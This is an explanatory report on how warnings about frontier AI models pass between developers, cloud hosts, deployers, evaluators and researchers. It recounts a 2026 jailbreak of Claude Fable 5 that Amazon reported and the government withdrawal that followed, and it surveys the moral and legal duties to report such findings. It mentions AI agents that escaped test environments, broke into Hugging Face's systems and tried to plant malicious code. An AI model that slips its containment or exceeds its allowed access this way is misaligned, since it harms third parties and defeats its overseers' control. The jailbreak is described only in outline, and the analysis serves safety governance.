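# Who must act on a warning about a frontier AI model: developers, cloud hosts, deployers, evaluators and researchers

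## The organisations that can hold a warning about a frontier model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, then sell access directly and through other businesses. Other people then use the models in settings the developers never see. Occasionally one of them discovers something alarming, such as that a model will explain how to make a weapon if asked in the right way, or that a customer is using it to break into other people's computers. The discovery helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Several cases in 2026 made it urgent to settle who has to pass on such a warning, who has to act on it, and who should judge how serious it is.

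Five kinds of party are likely to come by such knowledge. The developer trains the model. It controls a closed model by keeping the trained parameters (the weights) to itself, whereas anyone can download, copy and change an open-weight model. A cloud host sells access to other developers' models on its own computing platform, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does through Amazon Bedrock. A deployer builds a product or an internal process on someone else's model, such as a bank's customer-service assistant or a hospital's system for summarising notes. A third-party evaluator is an outside body, private or public, that tests a model with the developer's permission. An independent researcher has no such arrangement and probes the model much as any paying user could.

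Writers use these labels differently. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call evaluators under contract second parties and reserve "third party" for researchers who have no contract with the developer, listed above as independent researchers.

One company can also fill several roles. Amazon hosts Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock and, like Anthropic and OpenAI, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop frontier models. So a cloud host that finds a problem with a model may hold a warning about a competitor's product.

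### Who sees a request to a closed model

Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on Claude, which it buys through Bedrock. When a customer types a question, the insurer's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions that set the model's role and limits) and perhaps the customer's policy, then sends everything to Bedrock. AWS runs this input through its copy of the model and returns an answer, which the insurer shows to the customer.

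The customer sees a question and an answer, but not the instructions around them. The insurer can log the whole exchange and everything its other customers type. AWS encourages businesses to monitor their own applications for changes in use and to add their own input checks. But the insurer does not know what other deployers see. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, finds that each organisation in the chain can see only the instructions it contributed.

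AWS carries all the traffic, but what it keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it does not retain requests to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two more capable models, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days and scans it automatically, and its staff may read any traffic this flags, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Customers who qualify for a special programme are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged traffic.

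Anthropic, which built the model, sees none of this. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs, and that developers have no access to those accounts, so they can't see the logs, prompts or answers. If the insurer had bought Fable 5 directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would hold the exchange, because it keeps prompts and outputs of its most capable models for at least 30 days.

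Whether the developer or the cloud host reviews a model's traffic is a commercial choice, and it has already changed once. When Fable 5 first appeared on Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they let Anthropic hold their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it needed the traffic to catch new kinds of attack. It also reports objections from Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, who argued that Bedrock's value had been its position as neutral ground between businesses and developers, and from a German practitioner, who called the change a deal breaker. AWS has since retired the arrangement, reviews the traffic itself and shares no customer content with developers. Confidentiality is a large part of what customers are paying for, but it means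 that the people who know the model best no longer see new attacks on it that come through Bedrock.

According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a study of how regulated firms come to use AI, a risk in a supply chain may arise from the interaction of several firms' components and appear only in use. The study adds that firms tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. An insurer using Anthropic's model may therefore be the first to meet a problem that Anthropic's tests could not have produced, and may lack the background to recognise it.

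### Four kinds of finding

A finding is evidence that a model can do, has done, or can be made to do something dangerous. Separating findings into four kinds is useful because different people come across each kind and each needs a different remedy.

A dangerous capability is something the model can do regardless of who asks. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats*, an older proposal to the US Congress, gives the example of a company that discovers during development that its new model can find and exploit security holes in simulated computer systems without help. Developers and evaluators are the most likely to find such a capability, because confirming it takes systematic testing. There may be nothing in the model to repair. The proposal recommends restricting access to the model while using the same ability to find and patch holes in critical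 infrastructure.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does this for many kinds of harmful request. Anyone with an account can find one by accident. The developer can usually respond by strengthening the safeguards, but Longpre and Appel stress that a flaw in one company's model is often present in another's too. When it is, a researcher who tells a single developer has warned only one of the companies that need to know.

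When a customer misuses a model, the danger comes from the customer, and the model may be working as it does for everyone else. Whichever company keeps the logs has the evidence. Closing the account may be enough, though the customer can open another one elsewhere.

The fourth kind is an unauthorised action by the model itself, meaning something that nobody asked for or permitted. It arises with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, lists recent cases in which agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Since there is no customer to ban, someone has to stop the agents themselves and work out why the containment failed, and often only the developer has the records for that.

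These kinds of warning overlap. A jailbreak is more serious the more capable the model is, and the victim of a break-in may be unable to tell whether a criminal ordered it or an agent strayed into it. The industry's own scheme uses different categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement of March 2025 under which member companies exchange three types of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats to the models such as theft or tampering, and capabilities of concern. The scheme treats model autonomy as a capability but has no separate category for actions a model has already taken on its own, which looks like a gap after the summer of 2026.

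### Findings, near misses and incidents

A finding does not require an event. For example, an evaluator might show in a laboratory that a model can write working attack software, without anyone being harmed. An incident is an event in which a model's behaviour or misuse has affected real people or systems. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not, such as when an agent under test tries to log in to an outside company's server and a firewall stops it.

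Other writers draw these boundaries differently, so anyone comparing reporting schemes has to check which definition each one uses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents but treat "issues", the underlying conditions that make an incident possible, as a separate category. They note that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. An expert group of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, proposed a narrower definition, summarised in *Name it to tame it*, under which an AI incident requires actual harm and anything merely potential is a hazard. The blocked login would be an incident under Wei and Heim's definition and a hazard under the OECD group's.

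The choice of words matters because reporting duties usually attach to incidents. The Frontier Model Forum expects many near misses to fall below the threshold for formal reports. It prefers voluntary channels for them because it thinks broad mandates bury serious signals and make companies wary of sharing anything. GovAI wants mandatory regimes to cover near misses. The Forum's worry about noise is fair, but its position calls for some caution because it represents the companies that would have to report. GovAI has the stronger recent evidence. By its account, the public learned of the latest incidents only through researchers, government evaluators and disclosures by the companies involved, and California officials judged that even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, fell short of the state's reporting threshold. A rule that misses an event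 of that size is unlikely to catch the smaller ones that came before it.

### What has to happen to a warning

For a warning to do any good, someone has to notice the danger, report it to a person or body that can use the information, judge how severe it is, fix the model or restrict its use, and tell the people at risk. These are separate tasks, and doing one doesn't ensure that the next gets done.

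Longpre and Appel write that researchers lack clarity about what to report, when, and to whom, so many report nothing and others tell only one developer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an organisation can have a mechanism for receiving reports without the capacity to act on them. Warnings can also go unheeded within a single company. OpenAI had the logs, the model and the power to stop the tests, yet Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relates, from OpenAI's own technical report, that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

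Each step also takes a particular power, and the five holders have very different shares of them. The table below assumes a closed model.

| Holder | See the logs | Reproduce the finding | Change the model | Cut off access | Warn those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own service and internal tests; not customer traffic on a host such as Bedrock | Yes, with the fullest access | Yes | Its own customers directly; a host's customers through the host | Its own customers; others through the host or by a public notice |
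| Cloud host | Whatever it retains, which varies by model | Yes, on the version it hosts | No, though it can add filters | Yes, for one customer or for everyone on its platform | Its business customers, but seldom their users |
| Deployer | Its own application only | Often, within its own product | No, though it can alter its instructions or switch models | Its own users | Its own users |
| Third-party evaluator | Its own tests, and whatever the developer opens to it | Yes, while its access lasts | No | No | By publishing, within the terms of its agreement |
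| Independent researcher | Their own sessions only | Yes, on versions open to the public | No | No | By publishing, at their own legal risk |

Only the developer can change the model, but it cannot withdraw the model everywhere by itself. In June 2026, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access to Claude Fable 5, citing a US government directive. Developers, cloud hosts, deployers, evaluators and researchers can all notice something wrong.

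The party that knows of a danger is often not the party that can act on it, and no one is answerable for the handover between them. This is a familiar problem when responsibility is spread over many firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), drawing on work by Cobbe and colleagues, traces it partly to an "accountability horizon", meaning that a company cannot see past its own contractual partners. Warnings lack an owner, a party answerable for making sure that someone assesses them and acts on them. The Federation of American Scientists noted this gap in its proposal, complaining that nobody clearly owned the response to particular kinds of AI-powered threat.

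The Hugging Face break-in shows how far a competent holder of a warning can get without such an owner. Hugging Face was the victim and did not belong to any of the five groups. Its monitoring software flagged an intruder, and its staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, closed the hole and replaced the stolen credentials. The company reported the attack to law enforcement, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, advised users to change their access tokens. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it, or even whether that model was a closed one with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one with none, so it could not know which developer to call.

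The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI later asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened, and they published 91 pages on it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, a period that began after the earliest warning signs in OpenAI's own account.

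## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Unlike Hugging Face, which a month later could not tell whose model had attacked it, Amazon knew who had built the model, and its chief executive could reach the US Treasury secretary by phone. The model was offline worldwide three days after its release, and the people involved have given conflicting accounts of what happened in between.

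### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use the model to find and fix holes in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own history of the affair, explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that only requests that looked plainly safe got through.

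Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private testers helped Anthropic attack these safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. After the release, Amazon's researchers had found a narrower jailbreak by Thursday 11 June, through their own tests rather than the routine monitoring of customers' traffic that cloud hosts carry out.

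Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had a call booked with White House officials that Thursday on another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest reconstruction, relying for this part on two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. The sources said Jassy brought up the jailbreak, the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because attacks using it could threaten the financial system. Jassy reportedly also told him he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other developers.

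Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the five found a workaround themselves. Six independent discoveries would be much stronger evidence than one discovery and five calls from worried companies, but neither outlet names the five or describes what they found.

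A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. US officials also treat giving such technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered non-citizens living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

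### Where the accounts conflict

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic of the jailbreak, but do not say who told them so. Kahn (2026), also writing in Fortune, had reported three days earlier that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic's history does not give a date either. Anthropic had the report by Friday evening, because its statement that night described reviewing it. Nobody has established whether the report reached Anthropic before Jassy spoke to the White House.

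Whichever account is correct, Anthropic had very little time, because Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent. Software security customarily follows coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes only once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Amazon published nothing, and a company that believes a flaw could help criminals attack banks has a good reason to tell the government at once. But once officials had the report, Anthropic no longer controlled how long it had to respond.

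It is also unclear whether the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions, who told Politico that the government had requested feedback on the new model. The sources in the later Fortune account, also familiar with Amazon, said Jassy raised the matter himself on a call about something else. Both could be true if officials had approached Amazon's security staff separately. Amazon's spokesperson would say only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Answering an official request looks better for Amazon than making an unprompted complaint about a competitor's product, so the Politico source's version needs more support than one anonymous source.

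Accounts conflict over whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's version on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless, and that on Friday the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that the first call contained no details of the flaw, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

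The two versions differ less than they seem to. In both, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and kept the model running until the order arrived. The government may be calling a refusal what Anthropic remembers as a disagreement over severity. No one could have built a proper fix in 90 minutes, since Anthropic's eventual fix took more than two weeks, so on Friday afternoon the company could only withdraw the model or argue about it.

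The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for acting. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* attributes part of the decision to a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access, though Nolan notes that Semafor could not say what the evidence was. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House never raised the subject in its conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond a list the government had approved. The administration was also already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. Amazon's report therefore reached officials who already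 distrusted Anthropic, and it is hard to say what the same report about another developer would have led to.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, to read Amazon's report. She set up the first programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. She judged that the model had done ordinary defensive work, some of which the researchers had to finish by hand. She thought that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at helping defenders.

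Anthropic picked Moussouris, which is a reason for some caution about her verdict, though she has said in an Atlantic article that the company is not paying her (quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Willison 2026). Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, came to a similar view. According to GeekWire, he told the Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was far from dangerous information. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report when they signed, so the letter is better evidence of what security professionals thought of the policy than of how bad the jailbreak was.

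Anthropic then gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models, a comparison that would have been most useful before the order. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers only capabilities that other models already offered.

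That is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers extracted, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker might have extracted the same way. It also comes from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic says the technique got answers only to harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, and Moussouris's reading fits this. Nothing Moussouris or Morris describes comes close to Fox Business's report that the workaround had opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

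Part of the officials' reply to Moussouris was personal. Kahn, citing Axios, reports that an unnamed source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly. Sacks gave a more substantial answer, that a bypass that lets people use a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Another official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set.

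Anthropic judged the danger of the jailbreak by what it had produced so far, while the officials judged it by the power of the model behind the safeguards. The officials' approach makes some sense in the first hours, when nobody knows how far a bypass extends, and Anthropic had itself spent months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The approach is much harder to defend once somebody has checked the extent of the bypass. Anthropic has said that no developer can currently make a model immune to every jailbreak. If that is right, a rule that treats any jailbreak of a powerful model as an emergency would keep all such models off the market.

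The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, could have done the checking. It is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that CAISI took part in the talks on Monday 15 June, three days after the models went offline. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it does not show what CAISI thought of Amazon's particular finding. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that no review across government agencies had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global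 (2026).

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That counts against Moussouris's claim that no meaningful fix was possible, but supports her warning about the drawbacks of a fix, because the classifier wrongly blocks routine coding and debugging more often. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, describe a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

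### Amazon as investor, host and competitor

Amazon, which reported Anthropic, had a larger financial interest in the company than most others did. It had invested at least $13 billion by June. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens in percentage terms and its pre-tax gain on the investment at $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon also sells Anthropic computing power, keeps a fee on the Claude access it resells through Bedrock, and builds competing models.

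Anthropic warns investors in its October 2026 IPO prospectus that depending on a few cloud companies that also invest in it and buy from it could lead to conflicts of interest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, and sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

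As a shareholder and reseller, Amazon stood to lose from the withdrawal of Anthropic's best model, but it stood to gain as a competitor. Fortune (2026) cites analysts who suspected a competitive motive, and notes that Amazon also owns part of a rival developer. A more charitable explanation is that Amazon's researchers were alarmed and the company wanted officials to know. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that his worry extended to all frontier models, which would fit this explanation, but that detail comes from people familiar with Amazon. Outsiders cannot determine the company's motive from the size of its shareholdings.

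Amazon's motive also doesn't settle whether its report was right. Whether it acted as a rival or as a friendly investor, it could have found a real flaw or exaggerated a trivial one. A quick test by someone with no stake in the answer, run before the government acted, would have settled the question.

### Who owned each step

Once Fable 5 was on sale, nobody outside Anthropic was responsible for looking for jailbreaks in it. Amazon looked for them anyway and has not explained why. This search was the part of the process that went best, and it depended on a cloud host with skilled researchers choosing to test another company's model.

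No one was responsible for delivering the warning either. It went from researchers to their chief executive, then to White House officials on a call about something else, and then to the Treasury secretary, who does not run the government's AI testing centre. Anthropic did not open a dedicated programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 until the model became available again. An executive order of 2 June had provided for a federal clearinghouse that might have taken such a report, but the government was still setting it up.

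Amazon thought the finding was serious enough to raise with the White House, Anthropic thought it was minor, and government officials sided with Amazon. No one had the authority to decide who was right, and the parties had no common scale for severity, which is why Anthropic later published a draft of one. The officials' view prevailed because they had legal power over the model's distribution, regardless of their ability to assess the model.

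Changing the model was the only step that was clearly one party's responsibility, since only Anthropic could retrain its classifiers. Anthropic could also take the model down, but the government showed that it could force that decision, though its method may not be legal. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because Commerce had relied on powers that Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems.

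The last task, telling the people affected, went worst. If the behaviour in Amazon's report was dangerous, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and their customers also needed to know, since those companies' models could do the same. But the order covered only Anthropic, and nobody had a duty to alert the others. Anthropic's customers learned of the problem when they lost the model, and the order gave Anthropic no time to warn them. Nolan quotes a British member of parliament, Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

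## When knowing of a danger creates a duty to act

If Amazon had kept its finding about Fable 5 to itself, many people would have said it behaved badly, but it is harder to name a rule it would have broken. Statutory reporting duties fall mainly on developers. Other parties' duties depend on moral argument and on the general law of negligence and defective products.

### Reporting, acting and following up

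People who say that a company "should have done something" about a danger can mean that it had any of three duties. A duty to report requires giving the finding, with enough detail to check it, to somebody who can use it. A duty to act oneself requires using one's own powers, such as retraining the model, blocking an account or withdrawing a product. A duty to see that someone acts lasts until a party with the necessary power has assessed the finding and either dealt with it or given a good reason not to. Whoever has this third duty is the owner of the warning.

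These duties take very different amounts of work. A person who knows of a danger can often report it in an afternoon, but making sure that someone acts on it has no fixed end and may mean going to a higher authority if a company ignores the finding.

The murder of Tatiana Tarasoff shows why reporting a danger may not be enough. In 1969 a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill her. The psychologist told the campus police, who held the man briefly and released him when he promised to stay away. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

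### Four grounds for a duty

The simplest moral argument starts from the premise that people who can prevent serious harm with little sacrifice ought to do so. The second premise is that someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a model can do this by telling the developer, so they ought to tell the developer. Few people reject the first premise when the example is a child drowning in a pond. The second is less certain, because the developer may ignore the message, and a researcher who broke the terms of service to find the flaw may be risking a lawsuit.

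A party that contributes to harm without knowing it has an excuse, but it loses that excuse once it receives a credible warning. Philosophers have debated this excuse in arguments about who should pay for climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* describes critics who think it unfair to charge countries for emissions before 1990, when few people knew what greenhouse gases did, and others who reply that a country can be liable for harm without being morally to blame. Excusing ignorance also rewards companies for not looking for dangers, so the excuse should fail when a company could easily have found out and arranged not to.

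A third ground for the duty is that those who help create a risk, or earn money from it, owe more to the people exposed than a passer-by does. Developers create the risk, while cloud hosts and deployers spread it and are paid for doing so. The usual objection to giving beneficiaries extra duties is that people often can't control whether they benefit. This objection has some force for a citizen of a country that industrialised long ago, but very little for a cloud host, which chose to sell the model and can stop.

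The last ground for a duty to act is having accepted a protective role. When someone accepts a protective task, other people stop doing it, so that person must do it with care or say clearly that they have stopped. This duty is strong but covers only the task they accepted. For example, an evaluator who agreed to test a model's hacking abilities has not promised to notice its chemistry abilities.

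### When several parties hold the same warning

The philosopher Iris Marion Young studied a similar problem in the clothing trade, where a retailer may buy through an importer, an exporter and a contractor from factories it has never seen. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) called the usual practice of finding and blaming whoever caused a harm the liability model. She still applied it to bosses who abuse workers, but thought it inadequate when harm comes from many firms following normal practice. In those cases, she argued, everyone whose actions contribute to the harm shares a responsibility to change the practice, which they can meet only by working together.

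These parties don't all have the same degree of responsibility. Young's later book, *Responsibility for Justice*, offers four parameters for working out what each should do, which Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, lists as power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In the AI supply chain, the developer has the most power over the model. Developers and large cloud hosts have privilege, meaning a favoured position in the system. Deployers and their customers have a strong interest in better handling of warnings because poor handling harms them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have collective ability because they already have an organisation through which to act.

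Gunnemyr thinks that taking part in a harmful process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. He imagines people who have nothing to do with child prostitution but could help reduce it, and thinks they might well be responsible for doing so. If only participants had duties, an independent researcher, who neither builds nor sells the model, might owe nothing despite having proof of a serious flaw. Gunnemyr also treats the capacity to help as a ground for responsibility, which seems right. Young's model fits a flaw in a closed AI model less well, because one obvious party can fix it. It better fits the lack of a route between the people who find flaws and the people who can fix them. That problem is more like her sweatshops, because every company can follow its own sensible rules and the route will still not exist.

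The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *The Tripartite Model* (2019) that a group can bear a duty of its own only if it has a procedure for making decisions, as a state or a company does. Her examples of groups without one include the international community, even though its members are organised states. Likewise, each AI company can make its own decisions, but the developers, hosts, deployers, evaluators and researchers who hold AI warnings have no procedure for making decisions together, so on her view "the industry" cannot have a duty of its own.

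Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that when only an organised group could do what is needed and no such group exists, individuals can still have duties to take steps towards forming one. Her main example, according to Gendreau's (2020) review of her book *Group Duties*, is a person drowning off a beach, where the strangers on the sand must respond to one another with a view to rescuing the person or organising a rescue. The equivalent for AI companies would be to agree on contacts, a common severity scale and a body that can receive and assess warnings.

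Other philosophers think Collins concedes too much. Igneski, in *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, argues that an unorganised group has a duty as a group when it can prevent a harm and its members know this or should know it. On both views each member has to do something, so the disagreement matters little here. A more practical worry is that each company will wait for the others. *Distributing Collective Obligation* offers a good test, which allows a member to hold back only if she reasonably doubts that the others will do their part and is ready to act in case they do. A cloud host that refuses to join a shared reporting channel because its competitors haven't joined would fail this test.

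### What the common law requires

The common law, the judge-made law of the United States, England and many other countries, is much less demanding and imposes no general duty to rescue, even when rescue would be easy. In Kansas, for instance, *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream* holds that a business has no duty to warn customers about severe weather they may meet on the way home. By the same reasoning, a researcher who happens to find a jailbreak and tells nobody would normally owe nothing to the people it later harms.

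One exception is a special relationship, such as that between a carrier and its passengers, which can create a duty to protect. A separate opinion in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Bjerke v. Johnson* would have found no such relationship because the victim had not lost her normal opportunities to protect herself. A deployer's customers often cannot see which model they are using or what instructions it has, so they may have a better case than most for a special relationship.

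A duty to act can also arise from a relationship with the dangerous person. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court ruled that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, such as by warning them or calling the police. The ruling could arguably extend to a company that discovers a customer planning an attack with its model, though selling accounts to strangers is very different from treating patients. The same court also later declined to extend the duty to threats with no identifiable victim, and most jailbreaks endanger the public at large.

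Evaluators have more reason to study negligent undertaking, a doctrine set out in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. It applies to anyone who agrees, paid or unpaid, to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. If they do it carelessly and someone suffers physical harm, they can be liable if their carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the victim, or if someone relied on them.

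A California dairy hired a consultant to help with safety and other matters, under a handshake agreement for $24,000 a year. Four weeks after the consultant inspected the site, a tractor's loader killed a 19-year-old worker there. An appeal court let his parents' claim go ahead because a trial had to settle which responsibilities the consultant had taken on. Courts elsewhere have found a duty even where the inspector, like an AI evaluator, apparently had no authority to make the changes it recommended.

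The Superior Court of Pennsylvania reached the opposite result in *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (2011). An engineering firm had tested the chimneys of a beryllium plant in 1971 and 1982 and found emissions above federal limits. It told the owners, but neither the government nor the neighbours. A neighbour who said the emissions had given her a lung disease sued the firm and lost, because the firm had never undertaken to protect the public. An evaluator that reports a dangerous capability only to the developer is in a very similar position. A claim can also fail because the harm was not foreseeable. The California Supreme Court cleared Dow Chemical of liability to women with silicone breast implants because Dow could not have foreseen the harm when it did toxicology research for the implants' manufacturer.

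Warning a government body doesn't necessarily give victims anyone to sue. In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals treated an agency's statutory duty to investigate child abuse reports as owed to the public at large, unless the agency had taken on a duty to a particular person.

### Warnings after sale, and the new EU directive

Sellers of products have heavier obligations. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify users who are probably unaware of the risk, whether a warning would reach them in a form they can act on, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. Closed models fit these conditions unusually well because the seller usually has an account for every direct customer and can message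 them all. But American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's machine or in the cloud. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not show that anyone was careless. Both the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component can be liable. If a firm builds a medical assistant on a closed model and a defect in the model injures a patient, the patient could claim against both the firm and the model's developer.

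Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, within its control. A developer that can still update its model therefore remains responsible for it after release. The directive creates no duty to report, but a developer that ignores a warning may have to pay compensation. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot recover for property used solely for professional purposes, so a bank that lost money to a hacker would get nothing. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Evaluators and researchers face little risk of liability under it because they don't manufacture anything.

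### One finding, four holders

Suppose an evaluator, a cloud host, a deployer and an independent researcher each discover on the same day that a series of innocent-looking prompts will make a closed model write software that can shut down a hospital's network. None of them knows about the others. The four grounds apply to them as follows.

| Holder | Knowledge | Ability to prevent harm | Contribution or profit | Role taken on |
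|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluator | Detailed and tested | Can reach the right people at the developer; cannot change the model | May earn a fee for testing; does not distribute the model | Yes, within the scope of its agreement |
| Cloud host | Good; may also see whether customers are using the prompts | Can add filters or cut off access | Earns money from each sale | Partly, if it monitors for misuse |
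| Deployer | Often limited to its own product | Can change or withdraw that product | Profits, and exposes its own customers | Towards its customers |
| Independent researcher | Detailed, but only from their own sessions | Can report, perhaps at legal risk | Little more than any other user | None, unless they promised others to report it |

All four should report, because they all know about the danger and a report is the easiest way to prevent the harm. The researcher's legal risk may justify reporting anonymously but hardly justifies saying nothing. The host has the strongest duty to act, since it can filter the prompts for every customer on its platform while the developer works on a fix. The deployer should protect its own product.

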